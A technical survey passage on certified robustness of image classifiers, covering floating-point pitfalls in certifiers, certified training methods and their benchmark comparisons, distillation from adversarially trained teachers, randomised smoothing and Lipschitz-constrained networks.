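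Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for such failures in a certifier whose software had been formally verified. The certifier compares the margin at an input with an upper limit on how fast the margin can change. That limit is usually higher than the true rate, so the spare margin might have been enough to absorb rounding errors.

For networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (a collection of clothing images) and CIFAR-10, Murray found pairs of inputs that were certified as safe but that the network classified differently when it was run. These failures occurred at ℓ2 radii from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. At the networks' standard radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, an attack on the certified test images found no such failures.

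Murray then considered an attacker who supplies the network. He added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic neighbouring numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, and the rounding errors remain after the large values cancel. The altered network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, an attack found a misclassified image within the certified radius. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST and 370 for CIFAR-10, and the search may have missed others.

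A sound certifier must therefore also allow for rounding. Murray calculates how far the computed outputs can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the perturbation set, and requires a correspondingly larger margin. This check takes milliseconds per image and rejected all the false certificates he had found. It proved almost as much as the original certifier on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of the loss. PyRAT also accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

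The same problem arises when the VNN-COMP organisers check counterexamples. Since 2026, they have required a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted input set, and they compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers do not penalise another tool for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that a result very close to the boundary can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

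## Training networks so that their robustness can be proved

A verifier can prove very little about most networks, including many that withstand every known attack. Certified training addresses this by using a verifier's method to calculate, for each training image, an upper bound on the loss across the perturbation set, and adjusting the weights to lower that bound. The resulting network is easier to verify, but it usually makes more mistakes on unchanged images than an adversarially trained network.

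### Why adversarially trained networks resist proof

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks of size 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a branch-and-bound verifier, given up to ten minutes per image, proved robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500. For a network trained at 8/255, accuracy under attack was 41.62% and the verifier proved robustness for none of the images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, found a similar gap even on MNIST. Their adversarially trained network kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.1, but the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten digits, with over 16 minutes for each.

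These networks may well be robust. PGD training lowers the loss at individual points, and nothing in that loss limits the bounds a verifier has to work with. Suppose that a neuron adds up n inputs with weights w₁, …, wₙ, and that each input may be off by r in either direction. The interval for the sum then extends to either side by

r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If each neuron has 100 incoming weights of size 0.1, the uncertainty grows tenfold in one layer and up to a thousandfold in three. With intervals this wide, most ReLUs count as unstable, and an exact search can have too many branches to finish. Wide intervals do not affect an attack, because it runs the network on one image at a time.

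### From bounds to a training loss

Let mₖ be a proven lower bound on the correct class's lead over class k, valid for every image in B(x, ε). The verified loss is

L_ver = log(1 + the sum of e^(−mₖ) over all wrong classes k).

This is the usual logarithmic loss with the lowest possible leads in place of the actual ones. The loss rises whenever a lead shrinks, so L_ver cannot be lower than the worst-case loss. With L_adv for the loss on the image that PGD finds,

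L_adv ≤ max L(x′, y) ≤ L_ver.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side and certified training the right-hand side.

Suppose there are three classes, and the correct one leads the other two by 4 and 3 on the clean image, for a loss of about 0.07. If the bounds guarantee leads of only 2 and −1 over the perturbation set, L_ver is about 1.35. Training can reduce L_ver by increasing the leads or tightening the bounds. Once L_ver falls below log 2 (about 0.69), every guaranteed lead mₖ must be positive, which proves robustness for that image.

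Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe a typical training run:

1. Start with small random weights, chosen so that the intervals do not explode in the deeper layers.
2. Warm up by training on clean images for a few passes through the data.
3. Set the training radius to zero.
4. For each batch, compute bounds on the leads over the current perturbation sets, and calculate L_ver from them.
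5. Update the weights to reduce κL(x, y) + (1 − κ)L_ver, where κ is the weight on the clean loss.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 while raising the radius to its full value and lowering κ. This ramp-up usually takes dozens of passes, and the radius grows very slowly at first.
7. Continue at the full radius with a lower learning rate.
8. Run a verifier on the test images.

At a radius of zero the bounds are exact, so L_ver equals the clean loss. Starting training at the full radius would make the bounds extremely loose, and the network could learn to tighten them by giving almost the same scores to every image, largely ignoring its input. Shi and colleagues (2021) shortened the ramp-up from zero to the full radius by adding a penalty that keeps the intervals from growing too fast and balances the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs.

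### IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

The main methods differ in how they do step 4. IBP training uses interval bound propagation, the kind of bound that takes the least computation. In *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, Gowal and colleagues (2019) showed that it worked much better than one would expect from such loose bounds. They reduced the verified error, the share of test images without a proof of robustness, from 78.22% to 67.96% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and from 19.32% to 8.05% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. They also trained what they describe as the first provably robust network for ImageNet, on pictures shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels.

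CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, uses tighter bounds where they matter most. It computes intervals for the inner layers and then works backwards from the output with CROWN's linear bounds. Using linear bounds in every layer can make training hundreds of times slower, so the intervals save most of the cost. During the ramp-up, the program can also move gradually from CROWN-IBP to plain intervals:

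L_ver = β · L_CROWN-IBP + (1 − β) · L_IBP,

with β starting at 1.

In both methods, L_ver covers the whole perturbation set, including combinations of values that no permitted image can produce. Training against these impossible combinations costs accuracy. SABR, which Müller and colleagues published in 2023, reduces the problem by computing intervals over a small part of the set:

1. Run PGD to find a harmful image in the perturbation set.
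2. Place a small box around it, with a radius of τε, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the perturbation set, shift it inwards.
3. Compute interval bounds over the box and train on the resulting loss.

With ε = 8/255 and τ = 0.1, the box allows each value to vary by 0.8/255 in either direction. The intervals start ten times narrower than in IBP training, but the box lies where PGD found the highest loss.

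MTL-IBP combines the two losses directly:

αL_ver + (1 − α)L_adv.

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. A very small α can be enough because L_ver can be large. If the interval bound on a lead is −200, L_ver is about 200, so a weight of 0.001 still adds 0.2 to the loss. In the settings that Kaulen and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, α was 0.001 or 0.002 at a radius of 2/255 and between 0.2 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's τ was also larger at the larger radius, between 0.012 and 0.029 at 2/255 and between 0.3 and 0.5 at 8/255.

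Researchers call SABR and MTL-IBP certified training, although their losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss and so are not upper bounds on it. The final proofs are still valid because the verifier in step 8 covers the entire perturbation set, but a strong verifier becomes more important. For one MTL-IBP network at 2/255, linear bounds proved robustness on 51.35% of the test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%.

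### Why loose bounds can train better than tight ones

IBP training generally gives better networks than training with linear bounds, even though linear bounds can be used to prove much more about any ordinary network. This is surprising, because tighter bounds make L_ver a closer estimate of the worst-case loss and so should be better for training.

Melis and colleagues cite an argument by Jovanović and colleagues that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise. CROWN's lower line for an unstable ReLU, whose input ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, can cause such a discontinuity. A common rule gives the line a slope of 1 if u is larger than −l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. If a weight update moves the range from (−1.01, 1) to (−1, 1.01), the slope switches from 0 to 1, and the line's value at −1 drops from 0 to −1. The bound on the margin can therefore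 jump after a tiny change in the weights, and the gradient before the update does not reflect this jump. Interval bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

Mao and colleagues found that IBP training, unlike training with other bounds, changes the network so that its interval bounds come closer to the exact ranges. The bounds are then much tighter than the very loose ones an ordinary network would have. Gowal and colleagues had already attributed their results to this kind of adaptation. However, a network that must keep its intervals narrow has less freedom to fit the data, and Mao and colleagues found that too much pressure to keep them narrow worsens the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

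The two explanations are compatible, because the first covers why tight bounds don't give the expected advantage and the second why loose bounds do less harm than expected. If the first is right, smoothing the loss should make tight bounds more useful. De Palma cites a 2025 paper by Balauca and colleagues that reports this effect.

In Kaulen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, tighter bounds on the output helped at a perturbation radius of 2/255 but not at 8/255. At 2/255, the listed CROWN-IBP settings kept β between 0.87 and 1, so training relied on the tighter bounds to the end. The highest certified accuracy was 60.94%, compared with 55.99% for plain IBP. At 8/255, the listed settings had β between 0 and 0.06 at the end of the ramp-up, and CROWN-IBP's best certified accuracy was slightly below IBP's.

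### Comparing methods over the whole trade-off

Every method has settings, such as α, τ and κ, that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. Until recently, most papers compared methods at one setting each. If one method had higher clean accuracy and another had higher certified accuracy, readers could not tell which was better, and different settings might have reversed the result.

Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A combination of settings belongs to a method's Pareto front if no other combination is at least as good on both measures and better on one. For each method and benchmark, they ran an automatic search over the learning rate, ramp-up length, training radius and the method's own settings. The search tried 100 combinations with each of three seeds, using fast bounds to estimate certified accuracy. The researchers then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks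 for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Every network had the same seven-layer convolutional design.

The table shows the two ends of each front, in per cent. The first pair of figures is for the network with the highest clean accuracy, and the second pair is for the network with the highest certified accuracy. The search excluded networks that fell below a minimum on either measure, so higher clean accuracy is possible with very low certified accuracy.

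| Benchmark | Method | Highest clean accuracy | Its certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of the next network | Highest certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 75.26 | 54.29 | 69.18 | 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 79.49 | 54.13 | 76.33 | 60.94 |
| | SABR | 83.10 | 60.03 | 79.90 | 64.49 |
| | MTL-IBP | 81.54 | 62.82 | 79.10 | 64.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 62.20 | 28.33 | 50.98 | 35.35 |
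| | CROWN-IBP | 61.43 | 28.72 | 49.73 | 34.78 |
| | SABR | 59.12 | 28.68 | 54.93 | 34.96 |
| | MTL-IBP | 58.82 | 32.55 | 51.87 | 35.74 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 34.24 | 20.79 | 31.92 | 21.82 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 32.38 | 20.71 | 30.82 | 22.20 |
| | SABR | 42.27 | 23.13 | 40.61 | 28.86 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.80 | 30.45 | 39.75 | 30.67 |

At the two smaller radii, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. SABR has the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, although their certified accuracies differ by only 0.12 points at 2/255. On Tiny ImageNet, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is almost nine percentage points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy is also much higher.

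Much of the apparent progress in earlier papers came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned old ones. At 2/255, the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues found in the literature for CROWN-IBP was 57.11%, with 67.60% clean accuracy. Their search raised these to 60.94% and 76.33%. One reason was that later researchers had removed κ, which gradually shifts training from the clean loss to the verified loss, and restoring it helped both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The newer methods were also poorly tuned. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's best published network had 20.96% certified and 30.58% clean accuracy, and the search raised these to 28.86% and 40.61%.

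At 8/255, there has been little progress since 2019. All four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front, and IBP, the oldest, produces the networks on it with the highest clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96%, or a certified accuracy of 32.04%. The best certified accuracy in the table is 35.74%, less than four points higher. With better tuning, IBP reaches 35.35%, and the difference between that and the best figure is within the variation between seeds. SortNet, a different kind of network designed to limit how fast its outputs can change, has a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a clean accuracy of 54.84%. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

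The figures in the table probably overstate how well the networks would do on new images. Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings by their accuracy on the test images, a practice that is common in this field but that they call problematic. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, holding out a fifth of the training images to choose the settings. The resulting fronts were worse than the originals everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. The smaller training set may explain part of the decline.

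Certified training seems to reduce the variation between seeds. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three seeds, the standard deviation was at most about half a percentage point, compared with the 28.9 points that Le and Cao found for ordinarily trained MNIST networks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the datasets, radii and numbers of test images differ, but certified training evidently doesn't produce such large variation.

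In this comparison, verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took about 1,300 hours. A shorter limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to about 210 hours and hardly changed the front, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend that limit for choosing settings. They also argue that researchers should aim for networks that can be verified quickly instead of using ever longer time limits to get a few more proofs.

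### Learning from empirically robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate on unperturbed inputs than certified networks, so researchers have tried to transfer some of that accuracy to certified networks through knowledge distillation. In this method, a "student" network trains partly by imitating the outputs or internal values of an already trained "teacher" network. De Palma and Melis and colleagues both use an adversarially trained teacher of the same design as the student.

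De Palma's method, CC-Dist, penalises the squared distance between the student's features (the values in its last hidden layer) on a perturbed image and the teacher's features on the clean one. The worst-case distance is as hard to calculate as the worst-case loss, so the program estimates it. PGD gives an estimate that is too low, and intervals give one that is too high by taking, for each feature, the end of the interval farther from the teacher's value. CC-Dist mixes the attacked features with these interval ends and adds the resulting distance to the loss of CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the leads instead of the losses.

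Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 41.31% to 43.86% and certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by one point, but certified accuracy hardly changed. The teacher has to be robust itself, since De Palma got worse results from teachers with ordinary training.

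Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, compares class probabilities instead. It minimises

(1 − α) · KL[teacher on x, student on x′] + αL_ver,

where x′ is the image that PGD finds against the student, and KL is the same measure of disagreement as in TRADES. The usual adversarial loss can always fall further if the correct class's lead grows, so it has no natural stopping point. Here there is one. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10%, the disagreement is smallest when the student's score for "cat" exceeds its score for "dog" by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother.

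AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and software, it reached a certified accuracy of only 59.80%, over five points below AD-CERT. De Palma's own CC-Dist networks averaged 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning of CC-Dist, or of its teacher, might narrow the gap. In the best reported results for each method, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is about half a point higher than CC-Dist's, but its clean accuracy is lower.

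Better tuning can matter as much as a teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, AD-CERT had 40.06% clean and 28.19% certified accuracy. One of Kaulen and colleagues' SABR networks, trained without a teacher, had 40.61% and 28.86%. Their search for good settings was much more extensive and used the test images, so this result doesn't show that teachers are useless. CC-Dist also has higher clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet than any network in their table. For a fair comparison, the methods with teachers would need the same search.

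### Veriphi's contrary result

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) concludes that certified training works on simple datasets such as MNIST but fails on CIFAR-10, for which it recommends PGD training. It reports robustness proofs for 67% of CIFAR-10 images with a PGD-trained network and 1% with an IBP-trained one, at a radius of 0.006 (about 1.5/255). These results would contradict most of the evidence above, but the experiment has serious flaws.

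Deshmukh and colleagues trained the PGD network with a radius of 8/255 and the IBP network with a radius of 2/255, then tested both at radii up to 0.008, or about 2/255. The PGD network's training radius was therefore about four times the largest test radius.

Some of the reported accuracies are also hard to believe. At a radius of 0.001, the PGD network's verified accuracy is 94%, so its clean accuracy must be at least as high. That would match the clean accuracy of RobustBench's leading network, although this network has only about 200,000 weights. On MNIST, the IBP network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at a radius of 0.01 to 78% at 0.08. This is impossible for a fixed network, because a proof at the larger radius also covers the smaller one. Deshmukh and colleagues drew 512 test images at random for each radius, which could cause differences of a few points but not 60. The study therefore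 gives no good reason to prefer PGD training for obtaining proofs.

### Whether a proof is worth the lost accuracy

CROWN-IBP training produced the provably robust CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench. The network's proven accuracy of 32.24% nearly matches its 32.64% accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. The leading network is more than twice as accurate, both on clean images and under attack, so training for provable robustness appears to reduce accuracy greatly.

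This comparison is unequal because the CROWN-IBP network is small, while the leader is far larger and was trained on a huge number of generated images. The CROWN-IBP entry is also old. Kaulen and colleagues' search found a CROWN-IBP network with 55.11% clean and 33.77% certified accuracy, which is more than ten points higher than the old entry in clean accuracy and slightly higher in certified accuracy.

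Melis and colleagues' results allow a fairer comparison, because each student has the same design as its adversarially trained teacher. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Benchmark | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, clean | Student, AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
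| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 |

On MNIST, training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy by about half a point. The student's certified accuracy is higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the student is certainly more robust on these test images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls by nine points at a perturbation size of 2/255 and by 20 points at 8/255.

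For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student is guaranteed to be more robust only if the teacher's true robust accuracy is below 35.84%. Future attacks would have to remove another six points from the teacher's 41.99%. This is possible but seems unlikely from experience with adversarially trained networks. For three strong networks on RobustBench, a further attack after AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.06 points. If a developer only wants the most correct answers, with or without an attacker, the teacher is probably the better choice. The same reasoning applies at 2/255, where the gap is about seven points.

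A proof is more useful when someone has to know which answers are safe from small perturbations. Interval and linear bounds are fast enough that a system using a certified network can check each new image and refer it to a person if the check fails. In one of Kaulen and colleagues' tests, linear bounds proved robustness for 33.63% of the CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, on an IBP network with 48.04% clean accuracy. About 70% of the network's correct answers could come with an immediate proof. But an answer that passes the check can still be wrong, and this network misclassifies more than half of the images even without an attack. Such a system makes most sense for tasks like MNIST, where certified training reduces accuracy only slightly, or for tasks where a radius as small as 2/255 covers the changes that matter.

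## Guarantees from averaging over noise and from bounded sensitivity

Certified training adapts a network to a verifier and works best on small networks and small radii. Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks also strengthen a system and provide a guarantee. Both limit how fast the output can change as the input moves, so the radius of guaranteed robustness can be calculated from the system's scores or votes for an image, without searching over the states of the ReLUs. Their guarantees are mostly for the ℓ2 norm.

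### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier f, the base network, into a voting system. The system makes many copies of an image x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most frequent class. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many copies:

g(x) = the class k with the highest probability that f(x + z) = k,

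where z is the random noise.

Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to use this vote as a provable defence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the vote shares alone can guarantee. Let pA be the probability of the most likely class under noise and pB that of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

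R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The theorem holds for any network f, whatever its size or design, but the guarantee covers only the voting system. A tiny change to an image may still fool f when it runs once without added noise, so a developer who certifies the vote and then deploys f alone to save time has no guarantee. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions (2026)* adds that smoothing is unsuitable when the output has to match the base model's, as in simulations of physical systems.

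### Why the radius holds

The proof is easiest with two classes. Then pB is 1 − pA, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(pA). Cohen and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. An attacker's change δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The correct class has a share pA of the original cloud, and it needs more than half of the moved one.
2. Nothing else is known about f, so consider the worst case: among all classifiers with share pA on the original cloud, take the one with the lowest share on the moved cloud. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
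3. Only the noise in the direction of δ matters for such a boundary, and it has standard deviation σ. The boundary is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from x, so the correct class's share of the moved cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. This share is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA).

In the example, a change of length 0.5 can reduce the correct class's share from 99% to 91% at worst, a change of length 1 to 63%, and a change of length 1.16 to 50%.

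No formula that uses only the vote shares can guarantee a larger radius. For any change δ longer than R, some base network has the same vote shares at x but a different winning class at x + δ. The true radius of a particular smoothed classifier can still be larger than R.

### Estimating the vote from a sample

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure works as follows:

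1. Choose a failure probability α, for example 0.001.
2. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
4. Calculate a lower limit p for the candidate's true share, using a method that gives too high a limit with a probability of at most α.
5. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

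If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies vote for the candidate, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius is about 1.14 instead of 1.16. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) calls this a probabilistic certificate, because it may be false with probability up to α. Certifying 10,000 images with α = 0.001 would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on the share is only α^(1/n). With α = 0.001, the radius is at most 3.2σ for 10,000 copies and 3.8σ for 100,000, so ten times as much computation raises the maximum by less than a fifth.

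In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. A prediction without a radius needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also force abstentions by moving an image almost to the edge of its radius, where the vote may be nearly tied.

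*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness (2026)* reduces the sampling needed by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It reports certification almost ten times as fast.

### Training with noise or removing it first

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, compared with a guaranteed radius of 1.16 in the example. A network trained only on clean photographs may classify such noisy images almost at random. The theorem still applies, but the guaranteed radius is then tiny or the system abstains.

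Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base network with Gaussian noise augmentation at the same σ. This kind of training gives little protection against attackers on its own, but with the vote, the certified radius grows whenever the network recognises noisy images more consistently. At σ = 0.5, raising the correct class's share of the vote from 60% to 90% increases the radius from 0.13 to 0.64, and raising it to 99% increases the radius to 1.16.

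Training with noise augmentation has a large effect on measured certified accuracy. For smoothing with uniform noise on CIFAR-10, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists certified accuracies of 10.2% with ordinary training, about the same as guessing among ten classes, and 69.8% with noise augmentation. Both figures are for changes whose absolute values add up to at most 0.5.

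SmoothAdv, a method from 2019, trains the base network on adversarial examples found against the smoothed classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) lists SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 63.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 43.0% for noise augmentation alone.

Denoised smoothing can use an existing classifier f trained on clean images by putting a denoiser D in front of it and taking the vote over f(D(x + z)). The certificate remains valid because the theorem allows any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a network. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. Their system matches σ to one of the noise levels the model was trained on and removes all the noise in a single step, since many small steps would be slow and their errors would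 accumulate. Purification methods such as DiffPure also add and remove noise but don't provide a certificate.

The denoiser is never exact. Write the added noise as σu and the model's estimate of it as σû. The denoised image is then

x + σ(u − û),

so the error grows with σ for a given error in the estimate. Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the classifier to tolerate these errors. For each training image, they drew random noise, changed it in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss after denoising, and trained on the result. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 45.2% with a classifier trained on clean images, 57.0% after further training on randomly noised and denoised images, and 62.8% with the worst-case noise. A denoiser therefore makes smoothing possible without special training, but training for the noise still brings a large gain.

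### One noise level or several

A larger σ increases R directly, because σ is a factor in the formula, but the added noise also hides the object and lowers pA. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and clean accuracy was 67%. At a radius of 3, the best σ was 1, with 12% certified and 44% clean accuracy.

The best σ differs from image to image, but a system can't just choose it separately for each input, because an attacker's change might also alter the choice of σ and invalidate the proof. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with two votes. The first uses a fixed noise level to choose σ and certifies a radius within which that choice stays the same. The second classifies the image with the chosen σ and certifies a radius for the predicted class. The final radius is the smaller of the two, and the failure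 probabilities add up.

On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by a relative 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise. The second vote increases the computation for each prediction by about 60%.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz network limits sensitivity through its layers instead of a vote. Write F(x) for the list of class scores. F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any two inputs,

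‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖,

with both distances in the ℓ2 norm. If L = 1, moving the image by 0.1 moves the list of scores by at most 0.1.

The certified radius follows in two steps. If the scores move by a total ℓ2 distance of d, the difference between any two of them changes by at most √2·d. This extreme occurs when one falls by d/√2 and the other rises by the same amount. A change δ to the image therefore reduces the winning class's lead over any other class by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. The prediction cannot change as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

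(winning score − runner-up's score) / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the guaranteed radius is about 0.42. For a correctly classified image, this lead is the margin.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that smoothing also relies on bounded sensitivity. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of its vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The difference between two classes' values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit, and dividing Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius.

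A large margin alone does not indicate robustness. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a much smaller margin but a guaranteed radius of 0.24.

### Layers that cannot amplify a change

Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, as *LiST (2026)* notes, but an upper bound is easy to get. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. ReLU has a constant of 1. A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W has a constant equal to the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector.

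For ordinary networks this bound is nearly useless. Twenty layers that can each double a change give a bound of 2²⁰, or about a million, although no single change may be able to achieve the maximum in every layer. Lipschitz networks therefore keep the constant of every layer at 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector but leave its length unchanged. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to do this:

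- A penalty in the training loss pushes every matrix towards an orthogonal one. This only brings the matrices close, so the bound is not strict.
- A formula turns unrestricted numbers into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, where θᵀ is θ with rows and columns swapped. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation.
- The training program starts from orthogonal matrices and makes each update along the set of such matrices.

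The network must also learn large margins, or its certified radii will be correct but too small to be useful. Multiplying all the scores by ten does not help, because it also multiplies L by ten. One suitable loss is the larger of zero and √2·L·ε − M(x), where the margin M(x) is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. This loss is zero only when the margin is large enough to certify the radius ε.

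These constraints also rule out some popular designs. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form, because the input affects the weights that multiply it. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Software errors can make the certified radius too large. Many programs estimate the largest singular value by a repeated calculation that approaches it from below, so L comes out too small if they stop early. Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in one widely used implementation to obtain certificates at a radius of 1.58 for 98.42% of the MNIST test images, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. Murray showed that rounding can also invalidate certificates.

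### Certified accuracy and prediction cost

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built the largest Lipschitz networks so far. They kept the matrices orthogonal during training and replaced convolutions with shifts that move some internal values to neighbouring positions. A shift doesn't change the length of the vector of values, so the Lipschitz constant stays at 1.

The table compares these networks with smoothed classifiers. Radii are in the ℓ2 norm, and accuracies are percentages. "Denoised smoothing" is Hedayatnia and colleagues' version with worst-case noise.

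| Dataset | Method | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 0.28 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, with generated images | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 84.3 | 74.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | SmoothAdv | 0.5 | 80.1 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoised smoothing | 0.5 | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 75.2 | 46.6 |
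| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1.0 | 57 | 37 |
| ImageNet | Denoised smoothing | 1.0 | 79 | 64 |
| ImageNet | Denoised smoothing | 3.0 | 68 | 29 |

On CIFAR-10, smoothing certifies more images at the larger radii, but LipNeXt is much more accurate on clean images. Generated training images raised the certified accuracy of a LipNeXt network with 256 million weights from 43.3% to 54.9% at a radius of 0.42. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy, so each further five-point gain needs twice as much data as the last.

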